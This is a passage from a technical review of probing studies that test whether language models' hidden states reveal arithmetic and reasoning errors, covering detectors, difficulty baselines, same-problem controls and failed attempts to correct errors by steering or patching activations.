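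The researchers think the probes most likely refine partial, noisy information about the result, which the model may not fully use when it writes the answer. Their probes predicted only the hundreds digit, so a successful reading for a sum of 603 would show only that the state contained evidence for the 6.

In the Qwen3-4B additions that Wen and colleagues studied, the last layer's hidden states formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write next. The states behind wrong answers mostly fell in the sparse regions between neighboring clusters. Such states could hold partial information. For example, a state between the clusters for 5 and 6 could lead the model to write 5 while a probe could still detect that 6 was close.

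Wen and colleagues' probes identified the digit the model wrote in 98.8% of cases and the true digit in 94.9%, but correctly classified only 82.4% of answers as right or wrong. They argue that the correctness probe mainly measures how close a hidden state is to the boundary between two digits, and that the hidden states contain no separate signal for errors. If so, a detector would also tend to flag answers that the model only narrowly got right.

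The 94.9% is hard to compare with Gemma's result because the researchers balanced the data separately for each probe. If most of the answers used for the true-digit probe were right, the probe would have scored well just by copying the model's digit.

In a more direct test, Wen and colleagues replaced each digit the model wrote with a neural-network probe's prediction of the true digit. This fixed 31.7% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B, 34.1% in Gemma-3-4B and 42.2% in Qwen3-8B, and left at least 97% of the right digits unchanged. The correction rates are far below the 80% implied by the results for Gemma 2 2B. The gap is probably due both to the longer sums, which had three numbers of 10 or 12 digits, and to the training data, because a probe trained mostly on right answers can do well by copying the model's output.

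### Decodable digits and related quantities

A probe trained to detect one quantity can succeed by detecting another. In 23 × 17 = 391, multiplying the ones digits gives 3 × 7 = 21, which determines both the final 1 and the carried 2. A probe for the last digit of the answer might therefore be detecting the 21 rather than the 1 itself.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined how common this is in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They used two-digit additions and multiplications and read the hidden states at the equals sign. For each quantity, such as a carry or a digit of the answer, they tested four things:

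- whether a probe could decode it
- whether its values formed a recognizable shape, such as a helix
- whether the evidence for that shape grew stronger after they removed the directions that encode related quantities
- whether the output changed when they altered the part of the hidden state that contains the shape

Before any adjustment of the hidden states, 89% of the combinations of model, task, layer and quantity passed the decodability test. The third test gave a verdict in 1,330 cases, and in 81% of them the shape appeared to come from related quantities. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

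Kumar and colleagues describe that count as conservative because each test had a strict threshold. Some failures on the third test were also inevitable, because the last digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the ones digits. Removing the directions for the product of the ones digits therefore removes the last digit too. Shapes that came from related quantities affected the output about as often as the others, so the model may well use them.

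The study covers only problems that the models answered correctly, so it can't show what the hidden states contain when a model makes a mistake. But it gives a reason for caution about Gemma's true-digit probe, which might be relying on the column sum and the carry even though the model may not have combined them.

### The 74% result from a recall task

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, based on a memory task, that models hold right answers without using them. It uses the term "procedural hallucination" for an error on a question whose answer follows unambiguously from the prompt. In the main test, the prompt assigned a word to a label, for example KEY1 = [apple]. After 256 filler tokens, it assigned a competing word to KEY2, and after more filler the model had to give the value of KEY1. The filler also repeated the competing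 word several times.

Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of these questions correctly in the probing experiment. When it chose a wrong word from the roughly 50 candidates, a linear probe on the last layer identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The rate was 39% with 512 filler tokens. In another task, the prompt gave the same label three words in turn, and the correct answer was the first. The probe identified the right word in 35% of such errors with 256 filler tokens and 12% with 512.

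Karim and colleagues introduce the problem with a model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry", but the 74% figure comes from a task that involves no counting or arithmetic. The model only had to retrieve the correct word from the prompt, whereas the answer to an addition problem doesn't appear in the question. The remedy they tested, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens, raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 0% to 99.8% with 1,024 filler tokens. The equivalent for addition would be to put the answer in the prompt.

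### Multiplication and division

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, looked in hidden states for the correct results of all four basic operations. Their probes output a whole number from 0 to 999 instead of a single digit. Each number has a distinct pattern of values on a set of sine waves, and the output is the number whose pattern best matches the hidden state.

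They trained a probe at every layer and counted a result as found if the probe at any layer identified it.

| Operation | Model's accuracy | Correct result found, wrong answers | Correct result found, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | No errors | 98.6% |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 73.9% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% |

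In about three quarters of the wrong multiplications, no probe found the correct product. Some of those products may still have been present in the hidden states, because the probes also missed about a quarter of the products that the model got right. If the miss rate were the same in both groups, the correct product would have been present in about 36% of the errors. This estimate may be too high, because a success at any layer counted, and with many layers some successes could occur by chance.

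In division, by contrast, the model gave the expected answer in only 5.9% of cases, but the probes found it almost every time, whether or not the model wrote it. These errors may have more to do with how the model expressed the quotient than with the calculation. The subtraction figure is less informative because the model made so few errors.

Štefánik and colleagues also plotted the probes' accuracy at each layer of Llama 3.2 3B and found a clear gap between problems the model answered correctly and those it didn't. They did not use this gap to build an error detector.

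A model may have computed a result even if a decoding method fails to find it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two much larger models on problems that required them to recall two numerical facts and add them. When the models answered correctly, the decoding method ranked the sum among its top ten candidates only 54% of the time for DeepSeek V3 and 46% for Kimi K2.

A limit of 999 also leaves out products such as 347 × 892, on which small models fail most often. Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits usually had the correct parity, but they did not examine hidden states. They suggest training probes to test whether the model still encodes a digit's parity after it has lost the digit.

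### Detecting errors in word problems

Sun and colleagues next applied their detectors to GSM8K word problems that require only addition. They replaced the original numbers with random three-digit ones and had Gemma 2 2B write each step as an equation. In one problem, the model had to add 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour. It answered 2,745 instead of 2,645, another error in the hundreds digit.

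Detectors trained only on bare sums classified up to 85% of these steps correctly. Detectors trained on the word problems were about as accurate, at 80% to 90%. Gemma therefore seems to encode the relevant information similarly in both settings.

The transfer result is the more convincing of the two because of how the researchers chose the steps. If a reply had no errors, they took its first equation. If it had errors, they took the first wrong equation, which could come later in the reply. A detector trained on these steps could partly learn to recognize later equations, where the running totals are larger. The detectors trained on bare sums could not have learned this.

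The detectors did worse when the model could phrase its steps freely. Detectors trained on additions of three- to five-digit numbers reached at most 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best probe for the model's own digit was right 87% of the time, while the best probe for the true digit was right only 69% of the time. Other probes trained on free-form solutions have done well on them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, one such probe reached an AUROC of 0.944 on Qwen2.5-3B.

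Probes might generalize better if they are trained on more varied text. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to read the numbers in prompts given to Llama 3.2 1B. The probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary text.

### Asking the model to redo flagged steps

Sun and colleagues also tested whether flagging an error could help the model correct it. They used the neural-network detector at layer 25, trained on bare sums. When it flagged a step, they added a short message and the equation up to the equals sign, and the model calculated the result again. The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong.

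| Message | Wrong steps fixed | Right steps unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The step looks suspicious | 21 of 178 (11.8%) | 22 of 22 |
| The step looks incorrect | 21 of 178 (11.8%) | 22 of 22 |
| The calculation is incorrect | 18 of 178 (10.1%) | 22 of 22 |
| The step is definitely wrong | 16 of 178 (9.0%) | 21 of 22 |
| I made an error and will add step by step | 11 of 178 (6.2%) | 22 of 22 |

The best messages fixed 21 of the flagged errors, or nearly 12%, without changing any right answers. The paper describes the 685 steps as roughly balanced between right and wrong, which would mean about 340 errors in total, of which the messages fixed about 6%. The test included only 22 right answers, so even if the messages damaged as many as 13% of right answers in general, they could have damaged none here by chance.

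The experiment didn't compare the detector with having the model redo randomly chosen steps, so it is unclear how much the detector contributed beyond giving the model another try. The method also has little practical value for plain addition, because a program that can extract the equation from the text can calculate the answer.

Wen and colleagues tried the same idea on additions of three long numbers and got worse results. Their probe checked every digit. When its prediction of the true digit differed from the one the model wrote, they added the "looks incorrect" message and had the model produce that digit again.

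| Model | Wrong digits fixed | Right digits unchanged | Accuracy per digit, before | Accuracy per digit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.08% | 99.98% | 86.3% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.6% | 91.3% | 72.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 88.1% |

The figures for Qwen3-4B are hard to reconcile, since accuracy shouldn't fall by six points if almost no correct digits changed. For the other two models, the loss of correct digits outweighed the corrections. Gemma-3-4B had the highest correction rate and was the only one of the three to get slightly more complete sums right (32.1%, up from 31.7%).

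Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's stored computations for the earlier text keep influencing the new attempt, and that a short message is too weak to correct an error the model strongly favors. They did not test either explanation. The task also differed from the word problems, where Gemma 2 2B recalculated a whole short sum, because the models had to revise a single digit in the middle of a long one.

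## Whether detectors read the model's error or the difficulty of the question

Models make more errors on hard problems, and their hidden states encode the problem, so a detector can predict errors by recognizing hard problems. In Yadav's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 92% of sums right but only 7% of products. On a test set with 1,000 problems of each kind, a detector that flags every multiplication would catch 930 of the 1,010 errors and wrongly flag only 70 of the 990 correct answers, for an AUROC of 0.925. It would do this from the operation alone, without distinguishing right products from wrong ones.

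Probes can also read many less obvious signs of difficulty. Yadav's probe for the size of a product worked almost as well on addition prompts, because the size of each operand is in the prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes trained on hidden states from before the model began answering competition mathematics problems. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard the problems are for people, but at only 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model solved them.

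### A baseline built from the question

To find out what hidden states add, researchers first need to predict errors from the question alone. For addition, such a prompt-feature baseline could be a logistic regression on these features:

- how many numbers there are and how many digits each has
- the number of carries
- whether the digits in any column sum to 9, so that a carry from the right would pass through it
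- the leading digits of each number
- how the software splits the numbers into tokens

Columns that sum to 9 may matter most in short sums, because a model that looks only one column ahead can't determine whether they will pass on a carry. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested this explanation on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different carry pattern. Both models did poorly on the hundreds digit in the two sets where the tens digits summed to 9, and did well in the other three.

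A rule that only checks whether the tens digits sum to 9 could match the best hidden-state detectors for addition. Two random digits sum to 9 in 10% of cases, and Gemma 2 2B got about 1% of its three-digit additions wrong in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. If all of those errors occurred where the tens digits sum to 9, the rule would catch every error and wrongly flag about 9% of the right answers. It would then be 95.5% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The study's best detector reached 95.4% on a set balanced the same way.

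Gemma 2 2B's errors may be more widely spread, which would make the rule less accurate. But the study's main results compare the detectors only with guessing, so they can't settle the question. The detectors did poorly in early layers even though the operands' digits were readable at layer 5. This is only weak evidence against the difficulty explanation, because a probe can't easily compute from separate digits whether two of them sum to exactly 9, and later layers may already contain that sum.

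Detectors that compare the written digit with the true one could have the same flaw. Under the same assumption, about 92% of the problems in the balanced set whose tens digits sum to 9 would have wrong answers. If the model usually drops the carry, a probe could find the true digit on those problems by adding 1 to the written digit.

A count of carries alone would be too weak a baseline. *Tokenization counts* (2024), a study of larger models, found no clear relation between accuracy and the number of carries. The errors depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers. In one group of problems, defined by the lengths of the numbers, the model always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

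Even a good baseline leaves some errors unexplained. If close carries fail independently, as Bie and colleagues found for some models, we can use the question to estimate how likely an error is, but not to predict which carry will fail.

### What hidden states add to a baseline

The simplest measure of the hidden states' contribution is a difference between two scores on the same test problems:

contribution = score of the hidden-state probe − score of the strongest baseline

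By this measure, Kazei found that hidden states improved predictions of whether Qwen3-1.7B's factual answers were correct by at most about 3 percentage points. The result depends on the baselines researchers include. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for a probe after removing the linear effect of prompt length, compared with 0.657 for length alone. This rules out length as the main explanation, but the probe may still be detecting other things that make a programming task hard.

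Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can also understate what the probe adds when the two use different information. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. On logic problems, a baseline of question features and token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.681 and a hidden-state probe had 0.683, a difference of only 0.002. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, although the 95% interval for that gain (−0.006 to 0.109) just includes zero.

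*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured this combined gain on two sets of cybersecurity questions. One set was multiple choice. The other tested recall by asking the models to name the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer was wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The baseline included the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities and agreement among samples.

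| Task and model | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states alone did better on recall than on multiple choice, but they added less on recall because the baseline was already nearly perfect. For Qwen, the identifiers in the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, probably in part because the same invented identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. The gains are more similar as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, at 14% for both models on recall and 16% and 24% on multiple choice.

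A weak baseline makes hidden states look more useful. When Li and colleagues added Llama's full written reply to the multiple-choice baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. When they removed the token probabilities and sampling information, the gain rose but the combined detector got worse.

For arithmetic, a baseline given both the question and the answer could do the calculation and catch every error. The useful comparison is with a baseline that has the question's features and the model's token probabilities but can't check the result.

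### Controls for other explanations

Each of the usual controls rules out a different explanation for a probe's success:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | The probe uses only the features in the baseline | Signs of difficulty that the baseline omits |
| Right and wrong samples of the same problem | The probe uses only the question | Clues in the text the model has already written |
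| Randomly shuffled labels | The probe can fit any labels, or test data leaked into training | Difficulty |
| Labels shuffled among equally hard problems | The probe uses only the error rate of each group | Differences in difficulty within a group |
| Fresh prompts | The probe fits peculiarities of a small data set | Difficulty, if the fresh prompts vary in it |
| Other formats | The probe depends on one layout or wording | Difficulty that is readable in both formats |
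| Layer chosen on separate data | The score comes from picking the luckiest layer | All the other explanations |

Randomly shuffling the labels is a weak test of whether a probe reads errors or only difficulty, because it breaks the link between the two. A probe that reads only difficulty would do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, just as a true error detector would. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter version that shuffles labels only among hidden states from the same position in the written reasoning. Each position keeps its success rate, so a control probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn that rate but nothing about individual questions. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. For addition, researchers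 could shuffle labels among problems with the same length and carry pattern.

Related problems also have to stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. If 347 + 256 is in the training set and 256 + 347 is in the test set, a probe may succeed by recognizing the numbers. Kirin found that a similar leak had inflated results in earlier work on the same model.

*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) describes a probe result that proved to be a false positive when tested on new questions. The probe predicted whether Gemma 4 E2B's answers to cooking questions covered at least half the facts on a checklist, as judged by another model. Its AUROC was 0.683 on 100 questions with cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. On 193 new questions, the AUROC was 0.516 at best. Averaging the last four layers raised it only to 0.557,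 and for a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, it was at most 0.519.

The drop probably has more than one cause. An AUROC of 0.683 from 100 answers has a margin of error of about 0.1. The fresh questions also seem to have been harder, since the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 28.5%. The probe wasn't reliable, but the result doesn't show that small models' hidden states generally lack information about errors. Sadasivan lists mathematics with automatic checking among the areas still to be tested.

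Testing a detector on a new question format does less to rule out that it reads difficulty. The addition detectors for Gemma 2 2B were still up to 85% accurate on word problems, but a probe that recognizes difficult carries could have reached that accuracy too, because both formats used additions of mostly three-digit numbers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested probes on models that wrote conclusions from premises. In its transfer tests, a baseline using four difficulty features beat every probe of hidden states from before the answer.

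Choosing the best layer on the test data slightly inflates a detector's score. Kazei compared 29 layers, estimated the effect using shuffled labels, and concluded that margins of around 1 percentage point over the baseline aren't evidence of a signal. Layer choice can't explain why Gemma's detectors were 95% accurate when guessing would give 50%, but it could matter if a rule that used only the question were nearly as accurate.

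### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

Comparing several answers to one problem removes the effect of difficulty, because the question is the same for all of them. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits a detector's overall AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = λ × AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between problems)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. A detector that uses only the question gives both answers in such a pair the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. If the data contain only one answer per problem, λ is 0, and a high AUROC can't show that the detector uses any information about a particular attempt.

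Difficulty alone can produce high scores. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions by the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was correct, based on the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution or the question.

Bulut then closely reconstructed a published probe that predicted success from the first four tokens of a solution. The data came from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had attempted each of 128 competition problems 256 times. Across problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, it was 0.496, no better than guessing.

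A probe trained to find differences within problems did slightly better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of them, the wrong solutions were a sixth to a quarter as long as the right ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

Other same-problem tests have found stronger signals. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports higher error scores for wrong solutions than for right ones to the same problems in four models, though the difference was small in one. In Kirin's logic problems, the probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and scored the right answer better than the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs. The question features and token probabilities did so in 52%.

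Question difficulty can't explain the hidden-state probe's 74% accuracy, but the visible text might. A simple classifier that saw only the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. Both methods worked mainly when the wrong answer came earlier in its reply than the right answer did, which suggests that they detected the model answering too early. On GSM8K word problems, the probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs, too close to chance to show an effect.

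### Finding the step that went wrong

A detector that locates an error would be more useful than one that only flags the answer, but an error's position can be predictable too. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied error location in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that wrote long solutions to hard mathematics problems. They restarted the models from many points in each wrong solution and measured how often the models still reached the right answer. They defined the faulty step as the first one from which the success rate stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the solution.

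Faulty steps usually came late, at a median of 70% of the way through the 4B model's solutions. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that always picked the step a fixed fraction of the way through. On 2,289 wrong solutions by the 4B model, a probe trained to find the faulty step failed to beat the rule in all ten runs. An average of five probes did beat it, but only with one of two training schemes. The labels are noisy because they rely on 4 to 16 restarts per point, so better data might reveal a signal that these probes missed.

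The researchers' probe for whether the final answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Eleven features of the written text, such as the frequency of backtracking, gave 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had set in advance for crediting the hidden states.

Gemma 2 2B's additions would need a similar baseline. Nearly all of its wrong sums had an incorrect hundreds digit, so always guessing that the error is in the hundreds digit would be correct for nearly all of them.

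### Alarms when errors are rare

Even a detector that responds to real signs of error can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare, as they are in Gemma 2 2B's additions. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of wrong answers it flags), its specificity (the share of right answers it leaves unflagged) and the model's error rate.

The share of correct alarms is

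sensitivity × e / (sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)).

With a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and an error rate of 5%, this gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. The same detector performs very differently at other error rates:

| Model's error rate | Alarms that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 93%, as for Qwen2.5-1.5B's products | 99% | 60% |

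At the highest error rate, nearly every alarm is correct, but a user still couldn't trust the answers that the detector leaves unflagged.

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but for a detector that relies on difficulty, they would change with the mix of problems. For example, the detector that flags every multiplication has a specificity of 93% on the mixed set of sums and products, but 0% on products alone.

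### Tests still missing for bare arithmetic

The same-problem control doesn't work directly on detectors that read the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model has written any digits. That state depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every sample of 347 + 256, whether the answer turns out right or wrong, and the within-problem AUROC is always 0.5. The hidden states at later digits differ if the earlier digits differ, but a probe could then detect a mistake that is already in the text.

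Researchers could compare problems designed to be equally hard. Swapping the digits within a column turns 347 + 256 into 357 + 246, 247 + 356 or 346 + 257. All four sums equal 603 and have the same column sums and carries. If a model gets some right and others wrong, a probe can't use carries to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, although it could still use the leading digits or how often the numbers appear on the web. Researchers could also keep the sum the same and change the solved examples in the prompt, which would alter the hidden state and perhaps the answer.

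None of the studies of bare addition discussed here reports such a matched test or compares its error detector with a baseline that includes the carry pattern. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* leaves open whether its detectors would work on multiplication, where small models make far more errors.

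## Attempts to make a wrong answer right by changing hidden states

A detector can flag a wrong sum but can't correct it. Correcting it by steering requires changing the hidden states so that the right digit gets the highest score at every step. Hongchao Zhang describes two ways of trying this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on a personal project page, *Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*. The model has 24 layers and got about 87% of five-digit additions wrong.

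A linear probe on the layer 4 hidden state at the equals sign separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 1.0. Hongchao Zhang first steered along directions based on that contrast. The final test instead used the model's output vectors, one for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with the normalized final hidden state, so adding the output vector for 8 to the hidden state raises the logit of 8.

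| Direction added | Layer | Highest share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between right and wrong states, added once | 4 | 1.2% |
| Main axis of the differences, added at every digit | 4 | 5.8% |
| Main axis of the differences, with adapted strength | 4 | 9.8% |
| Output vector of the correct digit, added at every digit | 23 (the last) | 100% |

The 100% result required knowing the correct answer in advance, so it shows only that raising a digit's score enough makes the model write that digit. The directions based on right and wrong answers can be used without knowing the answer, but the same vector has to work for every sum, even though the correct next digit could be any of ten.

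Even the 9.8% may not reflect any useful information about the error. If an answer has one wrong digit, replacing that digit with a random alternative corrects it one time in nine, or 11%. The page has no comparison with random directions, which would show how many answers improve by chance. The perfect AUROC also needs confirmation on new problems, because the hidden states contain 896 numbers and a linear probe with that many inputs can perfectly separate almost any labels on a training set of up to 897 examples.

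### How hard to push a digit

Hongchao Zhang gives a formula for the smallest push that changes a digit. Let c be the correct digit, p the digit the model would otherwise write, z their logits and w their output vectors. Without the normalization step, adding αw_c to the hidden state would change the logit of any digit d to

z_d + α(w_c · w_d).

The correct digit overtakes the predicted one when z_c + α‖w_c‖² exceeds z_p + α(w_c · w_p). Solving for α gives

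α_min = (z_p − z_c) / (‖w_c‖² − w_c · w_p).

The numerator is the model's preference for the wrong digit. The denominator is how much more the correct digit gains than the wrong one from each unit of steering.

Suppose the model gives 1 a logit of 20 and the correct digit, 8, a logit of 16. With invented values of 0.30 for ‖w₈‖² and 0.18 for w₈ · w₁, the minimum strength is 4 / 0.12, or about 33. At a strength of 30, the logits are 25.4 for 1 and 25.0 for 8, so the model still writes 1. At a strength of 50, they are 29 for 1 and 31 for 8, so it writes 8.

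The correct digit's logit must also exceed those of the other eight digits. Neighboring digits have similar output vectors, so steering toward 8 also raises the logits of 7 and 9. If 7 starts with a logit of 18 and w₈ · w₇ is 0.25, then 8 overtakes 7 only at a strength of 40. At strengths between 33 and 40, steering would replace one wrong digit with another.

The formula also ignores the final normalization, which comes after the point where the vector is added. In Qwen2.5, this step divides the hidden state by its root-mean-square size r and multiplies each entry i by a learned weight gᵢ. Steering changes r, but that rescales all the logits equally and doesn't affect which digit wins. The original value of r and the weights do matter. Including them gives

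α_min = r(z_p − z_c) / Σᵢ gᵢ w_c,i (w_c,i − w_p,i).

If r were 5 and every weight were 1, the example would need a strength of 167 instead of 33. According to the page, the median minimum strength was 28 to 34, a strength of 50 corrected 93% of the problems, and a strength of 100 corrected all of them.

### An error signal in written solutions

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Aojie Yuan and colleagues at the University of Southern California, reports the broadest set of attempts to use an error signal. They had models solve competition mathematics problems in writing. They trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the last token of a solution, using 100 problems from MATH-500, and tested it on 200 others.

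For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples, 0.721 for P(True), 0.676 for sequence probability and 0.674 for stated confidence. The probe did less well on other small models, with held-out scores of 0.811 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.724 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

A probe on the hidden state after only the first reasoning step scored 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier given the text of that step. This suggests that the probe used information absent from that text. But the language model's prompt included the problem, which the classifier was not given, so the probe's higher score could come from information about how hard the problem was.

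Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by generating five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Each model produced both right and wrong solutions for between 13 and 24 problems. The effect size d is the difference between the average error scores of right and wrong solutions, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

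| Model | Implied AUROC | Effect size d | Mean error score, wrong solutions | Mean error score, right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.561 | 0.363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.481 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.502 | 0.454 |

The differences were modest, so much of the 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B probably comes from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. In a fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, right solutions had slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

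### Four ways of using the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy with steering, selection among several solutions, self-correction and activation patching. They concluded that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning it reflects the quality of the reasoning but can't redirect it, although their results support only a weaker conclusion.

For steering, they scaled the probe's weight vector to length 1, giving ŵ, and subtracted the hidden state's component along it:

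h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Steering at α = 1 removes the component exactly, and higher values reverse it. Qwen2.5-3B started at 53% accuracy, scored 55% to 56% at strengths from 0.5 to 5, and fell to 47% at 8. Qwen2.5-7B started at 60% and peaked at 64% at a strength of 8. On 200 problems, an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so these changes are too small to show that steering works, but they don't rule out a modest benefit.

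The second method generated up to 12 solutions to a problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, these were the results:

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

Selection's failure is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.953, but it fits the weaker result among solutions to the same problem. Knowing that a problem is hard doesn't help choose between its solutions. Selection also doesn't change the hidden states, so its failure shows a weakness of the detector, not whether the signal affects the model's reasoning.

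Self-correction doesn't test causality either, because the researchers only prompted the models to revise their solutions. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points in both models when they revised every solution and rose by 1 point when they revised only those known to be wrong. That 1-point gain means the 3B model fixed about one in 40 of its errors. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, redoing flagged steps corrected a larger share, nearly 12%, but each step was a single addition.

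### Patching and the 7B result

Activation patching is the most direct of the four tests. Yuan and colleagues used problems that a model solved only some of the time, and inserted hidden states from correct solutions into new attempts. They either replaced the new attempt's states completely or blended the two sets, with α as the share from the correct solution. They also tried subtracting the error direction on the same problems.

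| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced with states from a right solution | 35% | 33% |
| Blended, α = 0.3 | 52% | 20% |
| Blended, α = 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2.0 | 61% | 47% |

The drop to 0% is the paper's main evidence against a causal signal. But blending the hidden states of the wrong and right solutions equally did far more damage than replacing the wrong solution's states completely, which brings in more of the right solution. This is probably because the two solutions have different words at the same position, so the average of their hidden states resembles neither. A model given such an average may fail whether or not the original states contained a usable error signal.

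Subtracting the error direction is a narrower change, and it raised the 7B model's accuracy by 14 percentage points. The paper doesn't treat this as a success, and the gain may well be chance. All the figures for that model are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the test had only 15 cases. If so, the gain was from 5 right answers to 7. A test that small is also weak evidence that subtraction has no effect.

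### What failed edits leave open

Several other studies have steered hidden states along directions that predict errors and failed to correct the errors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested factual questions on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Steering at six strengths corrected no errors in any of them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar failure for Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. The attempts included steering at up to five layers and using up to five directions at once.

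Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction in which to change the hidden states on logic problems, and none consistently raised the success rate. One way was to train the change directly by rewarding correct answers. The reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks the trained change did no better than a change of the same size in a random direction.

*Detection Without Correction* points out that these failures have at least two explanations. The direction may accompany errors without helping to cause them. Alternatively, the researchers may have changed the wrong layer or token position, or used the wrong strength. A probe's weights are a poor guide to what causes errors because the probe is trained only to predict them. If a model's hidden states contain both a cause of errors and a clearer side effect, the probe will mostly use the side effect.

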